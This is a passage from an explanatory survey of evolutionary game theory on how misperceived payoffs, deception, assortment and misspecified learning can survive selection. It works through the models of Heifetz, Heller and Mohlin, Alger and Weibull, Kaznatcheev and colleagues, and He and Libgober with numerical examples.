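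3. The bonus is stable when the two effects, weighted by the share of each kind of meeting, cancel out. If half of the meetings are open, this happens when 0.027 − 0.507τ = 0.5τ, or at a bonus of about 0.026.

An accurate agent can therefore gain from a small bonus while risking almost nothing, however rare open meetings are. Whether secrecy benefits the population depends on *b*. With *b* = 0.5, agents at the lower bonus waste less effort competing, and each earns 0.158 instead of 0.155. With *b* = −0.5, where one agent's effort helps the other, hiding types in half of all meetings lowers the payoff from 0.463 to 0.454.

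Acemoglu and Yildiz's game does not allow for small biases, because the row player either chooses l or does not. When nearly all row players misperceive, they earn 2. An accurate mutant earns 1 if the column player recognises it and 3 if not, so it averages 1 + 2ρ, where ρ is the probability that it is not recognised. Misperception therefore survives only if column players recognise types more than half the time. The same threshold applies to a misperceiver who enters an accurate population, because it earns 2 when recognised and 0 otherwise.

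Even a small chance of observing an opponent's type can still let mutants invade a population that perceives its payoffs accurately, if mutants may have any utility. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection 1, suppose that each agent has a one in ten chance of seeing the other's type. Mutants who value all outcomes equally can defect by default and cooperate whenever they recognise another mutant. Against residents they earn 1, as residents do. When only one of two mutants recognises the other, the one who cooperates is exploited, but the one who defects earns 5. Mutants average 1.29 against each other, so they spread. Tu and Juang give an example with separate populations where mutual defection is unstable at any positive chance of observation.

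The result changes if observers can be wrong. According to Tu and Juang, Pardo (2017) extended Dekel and colleagues' model so that an agent sometimes misperceives its opponent's preferences. Every strict equilibrium is then stable if the signal is noisy enough. Observing an opponent's preferences accurately one time in ten therefore differs from always observing them through a noisy signal.

Heifetz and colleagues also study noisy signals in the effort game. Each player sees the other's bonus plus a random error that never exceeds some limit *r*. They prove that the population still does not converge to accuracy. The limit on the error is essential because it lets players identify some agents as biased. An agent whose bonus is zero can't produce a reading above *r*. Such readings may be rare. If errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, an agent with a bonus of 0.05 produces a reading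 above 0.5 in 5 per cent of its meetings. They also don't establish how large the surviving bias is, so there is no figure to compare with 0.053.

### Displays that exaggerate

An agent would do best by appearing biased while acting on its true payoffs. In 2001, Larry Samuelson criticised models of evolving preferences because a mimic could show every sign of wanting to cooperate and then defect. *Recent Developments in Evolution*, a set of lecture slides, adds that selection would favour such mimics in any equilibrium where the residents' preferences differ from fitness, so a full model must let signals evolve along with preferences.

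The usual reply is that faking some signals has disadvantages. Heifetz and colleagues recount Robert Frank's argument that blushing after a lie is one of a set of automatic reactions, including a surge of adrenaline and faster breathing, that help an animal respond to danger. A mutant that could control these reactions would lie more successfully but respond more slowly to predators. On this argument, honest emotional signals last because the same bodily mechanisms serve the more urgent purpose of responding to danger.

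To model the idea, they give each agent in the effort game a true bonus τ and a displayed bonus *m*, both of which it inherits. Displaying something false reduces the agent's fitness by *c*(τ − *m*)², where *c* measures how hard faking is. Opponents see only the display and draw conclusions from it. The population ends up with

τ* = 8*cb*²α/*D* and *m** = 2(1 + 4*c*)*b*²α/*D*, where *D* = 2(4 + 2*b* − *b*²)(1 + 4*c*) − *b*³.

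The next table gives the results for α = 1 and *b* = 0.5.

| Difficulty of faking, *c* | True bonus | Displayed bonus | True bonus as a share of the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.053 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.053 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.053 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.053 | 98% |

Agents always look more overconfident than they are. As faking becomes easier, their real overconfidence falls but the overconfidence they display hardly changes, so someone who saw only the displays could barely tell the rows of the table apart.

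The exaggeration doesn't fool opponents, though, because everyone exaggerates to the same degree and opponents can allow for it. At *c* = 1, they correctly infer that an agent displaying 0.053 has a bonus of 0.042. An agent that displayed its true 0.042 would seem to have only 0.034, and so would look less committed than it is. Exaggerating lowers each agent's payoff by about 0.0001, which is less than a tenth of a per cent.

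If faking carries no penalty, opponents have no reason to believe any display, and behaviour returns to that of accurate agents. Heifetz and colleagues attribute this argument to Acemoglu and Yildiz. In the model, whether a bias can survive therefore depends on *c*. Frank's argument gives a reason why *c* should be positive but not how large it is, and the size matters because real overconfidence differs greatly between the first and last rows of the table.

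### Deceivers and the people they fool

In that model, everyone sees through the exaggeration, but Heller and Mohlin consider deception that works. In their model, an agent inherits a utility and a level of cunning. More cunning directly lowers fitness because, for instance, brain tissue uses a lot of energy and learning to manipulate people takes time away from learning to find food.

When two agents of different levels meet, the more cunning one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's utility, hides its own, and chooses what the victim believes the deceiver will do. The victim then takes the action that looks best given this false belief. A deceiver can therefore get a conditional cooperator to cooperate by convincing it that the deceiver will cooperate too, but this doesn't work on an unconditional defector, who defects whatever it believes. If the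 deception fails, or if the agents have the same level, both see each other's utilities and play a Nash equilibrium based on them.

Heller and Mohlin prove that a population of cunning defectors can't be stable, even when deception is easy. In *generic* games, where no two outcomes happen to give equal payoffs, everyone in a stable population must play efficiently, which in their model means that each pair earns the highest possible total payoff. Agents with the highest level of cunning can't deceive each other. If they played inefficiently among themselves, equally cunning mutants could behave like them when meeting anyone else and use the secret handshake to play efficiently with one another.

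In generic games where agents can punish deviation, the efficient outcome can be stable exactly when an agent can gain no more than the *effective cost of deception* by deviating while its opponent keeps to the efficient action. Each level of cunning has a cost, and the effective cost is the smallest value, across levels, of that cost divided by the level's chance of fooling an agent at the lowest level.

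In the Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation yields 3 and exploiting a cooperator yields 5, the exploiter gains an extra 2. Suppose that residents cooperate with each other but defect against anyone they catch planning to defect, and that having enough cunning to deceive some of them lowers a player's payoff by 0.5.

- If the deceiver fools residents 20 per cent of the time, the effective cost is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The deceiver earns 5 from those it fools and 3 from the rest, by cooperating. After paying for its cunning it has 2.9, less than the residents' 3.
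- If it fools them 30 per cent of the time, the effective cost is about 1.67. The deceiver now has 3.1 and spreads.

In a stable population of this kind, everyone has the lowest level of cunning. All agents cooperate anyway, so a more cunning agent would lose fitness by maintaining an ability it never used. The residents therefore remain easy to fool. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their wish to cooperate is also a misperception, so misperceived payoffs can persist indefinitely when the ability to deceive reduces fitness.

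If agents gain more from deception than they lose by it, the game has no stable population. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population then cycles between periods in which almost everyone is naive and cooperates, and periods in which agents of several levels coexist and play inefficiently. They leave the dynamics to later research.

Non-generic games can have stable populations with more than one level of skill at deception. In rock-paper-scissors, where a winner gets 1 and a loser −1, a deceiver can convince its victim that it will play scissors, so the victim plays rock and the deceiver plays paper. Suppose that this skill lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and always works on the unskilled, and that the next level up lowers it by more than 2. If half of the population has the skill, an unskilled agent loses 1 in half of its meetings and breaks even in the others. A skilled agent wins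 1 in half of its meetings but loses 1 for having the skill. Both average −0.5. Everyone in this population values the payoffs accurately, so lasting deception does not require misperceived payoffs.

These results depend heavily on whether equally cunning agents can see each other's utilities. In an earlier version of the paper, Heller and Mohlin also try assuming that they can't. The most cunning agents then always play a Nash equilibrium with each other. Every strict equilibrium in which both players take the same action is also stable, even an inefficient one, so hunting hare becomes stable again in the stag hunt.

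Slightly imperfect observation is enough to undo cooperation. Heller and Mohlin find that if equals see each other's utilities with any probability between 0 and 1, games like the Prisoner's Dilemma have no stable population, however much deception lowers fitness. As described earlier, if residents refuse to cooperate with anyone who might defect, they can keep out mutants that defect only occasionally. But a resident that can't see its partner's utilities knows that the partner may be one of these rare mutants, so it defects, and cooperation breaks down among the residents themselves.

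Stag hunting does not have this problem, because it is both efficient and an equilibrium of the objective game. It can be stable at any level of observation.

Deception also weakens the agents described earlier who can sustain almost any outcome by punishing outsiders. Heller and Mohlin find that if fooling such agents barely reduces the deceiver's fitness, an outcome in which everyone takes the same action can last only if it is a Nash equilibrium.

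### How well people need to recognise cooperators

How well people read each other's intentions is an empirical question. The standard argument for thinking they can is that people give their feelings away, for instance by tightening their lips. Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson replied in 2011, in a passage that Heller and Mohlin quote, that there is ample evidence of mimicry among animals and that some people get by through misleading others.

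The payoffs determine how reliably people must recognise cooperators and defectors for cooperation to be the better strategy. Suppose that people recognise 90 per cent of cooperators but mistake 60 per cent of defectors for cooperators, and that everyone's partners cooperate with exactly those people they take for cooperators. Let the payoffs be 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Someone who always cooperates then gets an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while someone who always defects gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. If the payoff for mutual cooperation is 4.5 instead, the cooperator gets 4.05 and does better than the defector.

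This calculation assumes that people can tell cooperators from defectors equally well in any population. Where most people cooperate, they have good reason to expect cooperation from someone they are unsure about. The first cooperators in a population of defectors would meet partners who expect defection, and who would therefore mistake fewer defectors for cooperators but also trust fewer cooperators.

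## When like meets like

When agents meet at random and cannot observe each other's types, selection restores behaviour that suits the objective payoffs, because rare mutants almost never meet each other. If mutants meet each other more often than they would by chance, a distorted valuation can be an advantage even though no one observes it. For example, two mutants with an urge to help will help each other without knowing that they share the urge.

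Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this assortment by the chance that a mutant's partner is also a mutant when mutants are very rare. This chance, here called *k*, is 0 when meetings are random.

Between siblings, *k* is 1/2 if each child takes its utility from one of its two parents with equal probability. A rare mutant child almost certainly has one mutant parent and one resident parent, so a sibling shares the mutation half the time. Half-siblings have only one parent in common, which lowers *k* to 1/4. The calculation is the same whether children inherit their utility through genes or learn it from their parents.

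Unrelated people can also meet others like themselves unusually often. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, students find half of their later business partners in their own class of 100. If a teacher changes the values of 40 students in one class, 39 of each one's 99 classmates share the new values, so *k* is about 0.2, however many other classes there are. *k* is this high because the students with the new values later do business together. If the 40 students came from 40 different classes, *k* would be close to zero, even if business partners resembled each other in every other way.

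### The utility that assortment favours

As before, let π(*x*, *y*) be the objective payoff of an agent that does *x* while its partner does *y*. Alger and Weibull find that selection favours the subjective utility

*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *k*)·π(*x*, *y*) + *k*·π(*x*, *x*).

The first term contains the agent's own payoff, and the second contains the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way. Alger and Weibull call such an agent *homo moralis* because the second term resembles Immanuel Kant's rule to act only on principles one could want everyone to follow.

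1. Suppose that all residents do *x* and a few mutants do *z*. A mutant meets a resident with probability 1 − *k* and another mutant with probability *k*, so it earns (1 − *k*)·π(*z*, *x*) + *k*·π(*z*, *z*) on average.
2. This is exactly *u*(*z*, *x*), the utility that a moral resident would get from doing *z* against another resident.
3. Moral residents have already chosen the action with the highest such utility. If that action is the only best one, a mutant that does anything else earns less than they do.
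4. If residents with some other utility do something that does not maximise *u*, another action would earn a rare mutant more than the residents earn. A mutant with a strong enough liking for that action can then spread.

Alger and Weibull prove the last step for residents who have only one equilibrium among themselves, assuming that mutation can produce a preference for any action. The theorem concerns behaviour, so any utility that leads to the same action does equally well. When *k* is zero, *u* is the objective payoff, which agrees with the earlier results for random meetings.

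In the fishing game, two accurate fishers each put in an effort of 4 and earn 16. If the fishers on each lake are siblings, *k* is 1/2, and moral fishers put in 3.64 and earn 16.5. An accurate mutant puts in 4.04. It earns 16.7 when paired with a moral fisher, who doesn't notice the mutation, but only 15.9 when its sibling shares the mutation and fishes just as hard. Its average is 16.3, less than the moral fishers' 16.5, so it can't spread. Assortment between hidden types therefore leads to restraint. In the same game, visible types who met at random became spiteful and overfished.

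A little assortment may not give moral agents an advantage over accurate ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, moral agents always defect if *k* is at most 1/4, so accurate agents do just as well. Moral agents cooperate two thirds of the time at *k* = 1/2, and always when *k* is 2/3 or more.

### Helping and Hamilton's rule

The formula simplifies when each of two agents can give the other a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to itself. Suppose an agent expects its partner to help with probability *q*.

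| | Own payoff | Payoff if the partner did the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | *qb* − *c* | *b* − *c* |
| **Don't help** | *qb* | 0 |

A moral agent gives the first column a weight of 1 − *k* and the second a weight of *k*. Helping is therefore better by

−(1 − *k*)·*c* + *k*·(*b* − *c*) = *kb* − *c*.

The agent helps when *kb* exceeds *c*, whatever it expects its partner to do. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton published the rule that altruism evolves if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the genetic relatedness between giver and recipient. For full siblings, *r* and *k* are both 1/2, so the two rules favour helping a sibling if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Alger and Weibull's theorem extends this reasoning from inherited acts to inherited utilities, and to games in which benefits and costs are not additive.

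### Whether the moral agent misperceives its payoffs

Suppose *b* is 3, *c* is 1 and *k* is 1/2. An agent earns 1 more by not helping, whatever its partner does, yet a moral agent prefers to help. This preference is a misperception when judged by the payoffs of the base game. If the agent refused just once, its partner would behave as before and the agent would have more offspring.

But *u* is also what a rare type earns on average, so it correctly ranks actions by their effect on the type's success. A single refusal saves the agent 1. A type that always refuses also saves 1 in every meeting, but it loses 3 in the half of its meetings where the partner is of the same type. Whether the moral agent is mistaken therefore depends on whether *u* is meant to measure the agent's own offspring or the growth of its type.

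An agent could make the same choices because of a belief. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) interprets the degree of morality as the probability an agent assigns to others acting as it does, but only as a way of expressing the agent's preferences. According to *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024), the moral term has much the same effect as a false belief that one's action influences the other player's. Experience could correct such a belief, as with the mistaken giver in the public goods game, but would not remove a desire to do the right thing.

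### Morality or ordinary altruism

An ordinary altruist adds *k* times its partner's payoff to its own. It behaves like a moral agent in the helping game, where it helps when *kb* exceeds *c*, and in the fishing game, where it puts in 3.64. The two utilities can lead to different behaviour in the stag hunt, where a stag is worth 3 to each hunter and a hare 1. If everyone hunts hare, an altruist that went after a stag alone would get nothing and its partner would still get a hare, so it keeps hunting hare. A moral agent also considers what would happen if both hunted stag, and it switches if 3*k* is greater than 1.

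Moral agents do better here, but Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen argue in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (2023) that selection does not generally favour them over altruists. They point to a loophole in Alger and Weibull's definition of stability, which requires residents to earn more than mutants in every equilibrium. If no equilibrium exists, a type meets this requirement without any comparison of payoffs.

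In one example, two people work on a shared project. Its output can depend mainly on the larger of their two efforts, in which case it is wasteful for both to work hard. In some versions of this game, altruists have no equilibrium unless they can randomise between a high and a low effort. If they can, they earn more than moral agents, who all choose the same middling effort because each considers what would happen if both people made it.

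Moral agents can avoid this disadvantage by asking what would happen if everyone randomised as they do. Akdeniz and colleagues prove that every equilibrium among such agents is also an equilibrium among altruists, but the hare-hunting altruists show that the reverse is not true. Their earlier paper, *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020), also gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's central theorem and a way to repair it. There is therefore a stronger case that assortment favours cooperation than that it favours a Kantian motive in particular.

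*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) also connects assortment with concern for others. It argues that, in symmetric social dilemmas, enough assortment selects the same cooperative behaviour that would result if each player did what was best for the other.

### A simulation with neighbours

Assortment can also arise because offspring live near their parents. Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014), in *Evolving useful delusions*, simulated 500 agents on a random network, each with three neighbours. The agents played the helping game, with payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation was worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A cooperator who met a defector got *U* = −*c*/(*b* − *c*), and the defector got *V* = *b*/(*b* − *c*).

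Each agent inherited its own perceived values of *U* and *V*. These values were random at first, with *U* between −2 and 2 and *V* between −1 and 3. The simulation then repeated the following cycle.

1. Each agent played with its neighbours. It kept two estimates of how likely a partner was to cooperate, *p* for when it cooperated itself and *q* for when it defected. Both began at 1/2, and the agent updated them by Bayes' rule after each encounter.
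2. An agent intended to cooperate if *p* + (1 − *p*)·*U* was greater than *qV*, using its perceived *U* and *V*. One time in ten it did the opposite of what it intended, so it gained experience of both actions.
3. A tenth of the agents died. The neighbours of each empty site competed to fill it with their offspring, and their chances were proportional to their true payoffs in that round. An agent had about 30 encounters in an average lifetime.
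4. Offspring inherited their parent's perceived payoffs, but in 5 per cent of births these shifted by up to 0.1.

Agents therefore learned how their partners behaved but never learned their own true payoffs. For example, an agent that misjudged how much defection hurt it could find out that a neighbour usually defected, but could not discover its mistake.

Kaznatcheev and colleagues ran ten simulations with a benefit of 13/3 times the cost and ten with a benefit of 19/9 times the cost. At the higher benefit, most agents evolved to perceive a game in which cooperation was the only rational act, and none perceived the Prisoner's Dilemma they were playing. At the lower benefit, most agents perceived a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a minority perceived other games, such as hawk-dove.

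The cooperative agents differed in which game they perceived. Cooperation is the only rational act whenever *U* is above 0 and *V* is below 1, and the agents perceived several games that meet this condition.

On this network, theory predicts a sudden change from cooperation to defection when *c*/(*b* − *c*) reaches 1/2, that is, when the benefit is three times the cost. Kaznatcheev and colleagues take this threshold from work by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak. A cooperator loses *c* for each of its three neighbours, or 3*c* in total. Because offspring settle next to their parents, a cooperator competing for an empty site has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than a defector competing for it. That neighbour gives it an extra *b*, so cooperation spreads if *b* is greater than 3*c*. The helping rule *kb* > *c* gives the same threshold when *k* is 1/3. The calculation is an approximation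 for large populations in which payoffs only slightly affect reproduction.

Kaznatcheev and colleagues also tested an error about partners, which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky called *quasi-magical thinking*. People who think this way act as if their choice could affect something it cannot, even if they don't believe it does. For example, people cooperate more readily in a one-shot game when they don't know what their partner has chosen. The biologist Joanna Masel had suggested that this behaviour could result from a sensible habit of treating oneself as evidence about others.

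In the simulation, a quasi-magical agent counts each of its own actions as an extra observation of its partners' behaviour. Suppose it has cooperated four times and defected four times, and its partners cooperated in half of each set. An ordinary learner estimates both *p* and *q* at 0.5. The quasi-magical learner adds four cases of cooperation to the first set and four of defection to the second, so it estimates *p* at 0.7 and *q* at 0.3.

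With accurate payoffs and a benefit of 13/3 times the cost, the ordinary learner values cooperating at 0.35 and defecting at 0.65, so it defects. The quasi-magical learner values cooperating at 0.61 and defecting at 0.39, so it cooperates. When the benefit is only 19/9 times the cost, the quasi-magical learner values cooperating at 0.43 and defecting at 0.57, so it also defects.

When only quasi-magical thinking could evolve, agents cooperated much less at high benefits than the theory predicted. When only perceived payoffs could evolve, cooperation also survived at some benefits below the threshold. When both could evolve, the results came closest to the predicted sudden change. Misperceived payoffs therefore sustained more cooperation than quasi-magical thinking did.

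Kaznatcheev and colleagues conclude that an individual's perceptions can serve society as well as the individual, and suggest religion as an example. Their model supports a narrower explanation, because the misperception spreads only when cooperators benefit enough from having other cooperators nearby. An agent that began to see its payoffs accurately could exploit its neighbours for a while, but its offspring would settle beside it and defect against each other. They agree that cooperation would not emerge without this population structure. They also predict that people misperceive social situations more when cooperation is very rewarding than when competition is fierce.

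### Families, groups and rival groups

The same person can have a different *k* in different parts of life. Alger and Weibull expect people who can tell these situations apart to be quite moral with relatives and quite selfish in a large, anonymous market. People who recognise members of their own group should also treat them differently from outsiders. In the business example, when a student with the new values works with a classmate, the chance that the classmate shares them is 39 in 99. With an outsider, the chance is zero while the values are confined to one class. Selection then favours a degree of morality of about 0.39 towards classmates and zero towards everyone else.

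The degree of morality that selection favours does not depend on the payoffs. A fine for overfishing would change how hard moral fishers worked, but selection would still favour the same weight on the moral term, as long as the fine did not change whom they met.

Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, study small groups that are linked by limited migration and sometimes in conflict with one another. Individuals again keep their preferences private. If an action's consequences are measured in fitness, selection favours a mix of self-interest and a Kantian motive, as in the model of pairs. If they are measured in material goods, such as food, selection also favours a concern for other group members.

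This concern arises because food gained by one group member can affect how many offspring another has. It may harm the other's offspring if they compete for the same limited places, or help them if a well-fed group is more likely to win a conflict. According to Alger and colleagues, the strength of each motive depends on group size, migration, the risk of conflict and cultural loyalty. Knowing how often relatives meet is therefore not enough to predict how people will value each other's material payoffs.

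### When preferences determine who meets whom

In these models, family ties, location or schooling determine *k*. In Wang and Wu's model, assortment instead follows from the agents' preferences. One type that prevails there, called *parochial efficient*, values the pair's joint payoff if its partner is of the same type and values every other match at zero, even if it earns just as much from it.

Agents in the model choose partners and agree on how to play, and they may toss a coin to decide who takes which role. An outcome is stable if everyone wants to keep to their agreement and no two agents would both rather leave their partners for each other. When types are visible, parochial efficient agents pair with their own kind and choose the actions with the highest joint payoff.

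In one example, two agents earn 3 each if neither yields. If one yields, it earns 2 and the other earns 8. An agent always earns more by not yielding, so accurate agents never yield and earn 3 each. Two parochial efficient agents toss a coin to decide which of them yields, and earn 5 each on average. No pair can earn more than 10 in total, so no other type can average more than 5 while parochial efficient agents do this. Wang and Wu prove that in every finite symmetric two-player game, parochial efficient agents earn at least as much as any rival type, however common either type is.

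This remains true when types are hidden, though it stops being true for the type that puts efficient play first and its own payoff second. In the hidden version, agents see only labels and know what share of the agents with each label belongs to each type.

Suppose an efficient pair has one role worth 4 and another worth 2, and both agents get nothing if they both claim the better role. An agent in the worse role could propose to another agent with its label that they toss a coin for the roles, which would give each of them 3 on average. But some agents with that label may accept and then always claim the better role. If fewer than half of the agents with that label are of the proposer's own type, it could expect less than 2 from the new match, so an agent that puts efficiency first stays with its current partner. A parochial efficient agent gets no utility from its current partner, who is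 of another type, so it makes the proposal even if its chance of finding its own type is small.

Agents in this model have a lot of information even though types are hidden. They know the current pattern of matches and the mix of types behind each label, and looking for a new partner doesn't reduce their payoffs. Agents who misjudged the labels or had trouble finding each other might separate from other types less reliably. Wang and Wu also compare payoffs only after matches have become stable, and leave the process of reaching stability to future work.

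Wang and Wu report a related result by Jonathan Newton, who in 2017 let the degree of assortment itself evolve. He found that Kantian preferences can prevail if their carriers also match only with each other. In his model a rule determines this matching, whereas parochial efficient agents seek out their own kind because of what they value. Wang and Wu suggest testing for parochial efficiency by letting people in an experiment choose their partners. If people cared more about joint payoffs with their chosen partners than with others in otherwise identical choices, this would be evidence for such preferences.

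## Wrong beliefs about payoffs that survive learning

The agents in the network simulation learned how their neighbours behaved but could not learn their own payoffs. Most agents, however, observe something about the payoffs from their actions. They can keep a false belief only if their experience is consistent with it or they are unable to consider the truth.

An agent that always does the same thing can hold a false belief that fits its experience. In an example from *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), an effort of *x* produces 10 + 10*x* on average, and an agent that thinks each unit of effort adds *b* chooses an effort of *b*. An agent that believes the formula is 26 + 8*x* therefore chooses an effort of 8 and expects to produce 90, which is what it does produce on average. Even if it considers the true formula possible, it can't tell the two formulas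 apart from its results unless it tries a different effort.

The other possibility is a *misspecified model*, a set of hypotheses that leaves out the truth. Suppose a forager thinks a tree bears fruit on either 20 or 90 per cent of days, when the true figure is 50 per cent. After 100 days, 50 of them with fruit, the evidence favours 20 per cent over 90 per cent by about three trillion to one. Bayes' rule can only shift probability between hypotheses the forager already considers possible, so more experience makes it more confident in the false figure of 20 per cent.

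In the long run such a learner settles on the hypothesis with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth,

Σ *P*(*y*) · ln(*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)),

where *P*(*y*) is the true probability of outcome *y* and *Q*(*y*) is its probability under the hypothesis. The divergence is 0.22 for 20 per cent and 0.51 for 90 per cent. It would be zero for the truth.

An agent's actions also affect what it observes. To account for this, Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined *Berk–Nash equilibrium* in 2016. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) describes it as a steady state of learning. The agent takes the best action given its belief, and its belief fits the data that the action produces as well as its model allows. If the fit is exact, as it is for the agent that puts in an effort of 8, the equilibrium is also *self-confirming*.

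### Firms that misjudge demand

He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, which they revised in 2025, let selection act on models instead of fixed utilities.

1. Each agent inherits a model. Two models compete in one population, and agents can tell which model a partner has.
2. Agents meet at random and choose the action that looks best to them given what they believe and what their partner does.
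3. Each group settles on the hypothesis in its model that best fits the results of all its encounters. Encounters with a common type therefore count for more.
4. The model whose holders earn the higher objective payoff spreads, again slowly enough for beliefs and behaviour to settle first.

Their main example is a Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms each choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus total output, plus random noise. Each firm learns the intercept, 12, from the prices it sees, but inherits a fixed belief about the slope. If both firms have the correct slope, they produce 4 each, the price averages 4, and each earns 16 on average.

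A misperceiving firm thinks each unit lowers the price by 0.5, when the actual drop is 1. Against rivals who know the actual drop, it settles as follows.

1. Because extra output seems to do little harm to the price, the firm produces 6. Its rival cuts back to 3, and the price averages 3.
2. With a slope of 0.5, nine units should lower the price by 4.5. The firm concludes that the intercept is 7.5.
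3. With these two figures, 6 units is the best reply to 3, so the firm has no reason to change.

The misperceiver earns 18, more than the 16 that an accurate firm earns against another accurate firm. It succeeds only because it learns a wrong intercept, which offsets much of its error about the slope. If it had kept the correct intercept of 12 and still misjudged the slope, it would have produced 12 units and driven the price to zero.

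The misperceiver also predicts its average price exactly. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani studies agents who fear that their model omits the truth but worry less if it has explained past observations well. Such an agent would have little reason to doubt the misperceiver's model.

A firm that perceives a slope of *s* produces 12/(2*s* + 1) against an accurate rival. It earns more than accurate firms earn against each other if *s* is between 1/4 and 1, and it earns the most when *s* is 1/2. Like the overconfident fishers, it then produces the amount it would choose if it could move first.

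The inferred intercept changes as misperceivers spread. When they mostly meet each other, each produces 4.8, the price averages 2.4, and they infer an intercept of 7.2 instead of 7.5. They then produce 5.6 against an accurate firm instead of 6. They still earn more on average, 11.5 compared with 10.2 for a rare accurate firm. The misperception can therefore take over the market even though it lowers everyone's profit from 16 to 11.5.

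A wrong model can gain such an advantage only if it excludes the truth. Firms that allowed for several slopes near the true one could learn the correct slope and behave like everyone else. In a single market like this one, as He and Libgober note, the advantage also disappears if firms can't recognise each other's type, just as it does for fixed distortions.

### Commitments that fit the situation

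In this single market, a firm with a fixed belief could do just as well if it believed that the price depends on its own output in a way that always makes 6 units best. He and Libgober call this an *illusion of control*, because the firm thinks its rival's output makes no difference. Like the fixed distortions described earlier, the belief commits the firm to an action.

A fixed belief is less useful if agents face several games without being told which one they are in. In another of He and Libgober's examples, agents choose among three actions, and each action's chance of success depends on which of two equally common situations, A or B, they are in. The next table shows the chance of success for several types when nearly everyone else is accurate.

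| Type | Situation A | Situation B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Always takes action 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Always takes action 2 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Always takes action 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Learns under an illusion of control | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The best commitment is action 2 in situation A and action 1 in situation B. No fixed belief guarantees the agent an average payoff above 0.325, even one that lets it respond to what its partner does.

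The learner in the last row has two hypotheses, both wrongly implying that its partner's action doesn't matter. Under the first, action 2 is best and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Under the second, action 1 is best and succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If the learner tries action 1 in situation A, it succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. The first hypothesis predicts this rate, so the learner adopts it and switches to action 2. It therefore learns which action to commit to without ever learning that its partner's action matters.

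He and Libgober prove that, for some mix of situations, only entrants able to draw inferences can upset accurate residents. This requires that accurate residents earn less than the best commitment would in at least one situation, and that agents can infer from their results which situation they are in. The situations must also differ enough that no fixed belief, or average of several, does as well as accuracy in all of them. If the slope of demand were either 1 or 1.001, for example, a fixed belief would still be good enough.

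He and Libgober find that in single-agent decisions, where an accurate model earns the highest possible payoff, no other model can displace it, whether or not the people who hold that other model learn. Learning can reduce the harm from a wrong belief in such decisions, but it can't make the belief do better than an accurate one. A second error may still help someone who already has one. Roel and Staab (2021) find this in *The benefits of being misinformed* for people who both hold wrong beliefs and misread information.

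Learning can also reverse which error selection favours. He and Libgober (2020), in *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, an earlier version of the same paper, consider duopolists who each receive a private forecast of demand. Some firms overestimate how closely their rival's forecast matches their own. After a good forecast, such a firm expects its rival to produce a lot, so it holds back. But if the firm also learns from prices how sensitive they are to output, it sees them fall less than it expected, because its rival has produced less than it expected. It concludes that output hardly affects the price and produces more. This second effect outweighs the first. Since producing more is an advantage against accurate rivals, overestimating the match harms a firm facing them if it doesn't learn, but benefits it if it does.

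### Misperceivers who do well only when common

Because beliefs depend on whom an agent meets, a model that fails while it is rare may succeed once it is common. He and Libgober illustrate this with two partners who each invest 1 or 2 units. Each unit returns, on average, the pair's total investment. Suppose the first unit is free and the second costs 5.5. If both invest 1, each earns 2, and if both invest 2, each earns 2.5. If only one invests 2, that partner earns 0.5 and the other earns 3. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so accurate agents always invest 1.

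Misperceivers think the return is *b* times the total investment, minus 6, and they learn *b* from experience. The true *b* is 1 and the true deduction is zero, so they have to overestimate *b* to explain the returns they see.

- When they are rare, they invest 2 with partners who invest 1. The return is 3, so they infer that *b* is 3. They then believe that cutting their own investment to 1 would reduce the return to zero, and they keep investing 2.
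- When they are common, they mostly invest 2 with each other and get a return of 4. They infer that *b* is 2.5. With this lower figure, investing 2 seems worthwhile only if the partner does so too.

The next table assumes that the noise in returns is normally distributed.

| Misperceivers' share | Inferred *b* | Investment with accurate partners | Misperceivers earn | Accurate agents earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
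| Close to zero | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10% | 2.92 | 2 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 1 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Nearly all | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |

While misperceivers are rare, they do worse than accurate agents against both kinds of partner. Once they are common, they behave like the conditional cooperators described earlier, and accurate agents can no longer exploit them. He and Libgober call this a *stability reversal*. They prove that it can't happen between two fixed utilities, because an agent with a fixed utility treats a given partner the same way however common its own type is. The example doesn't explain how misperceivers would become common, because selection works against them until they are.

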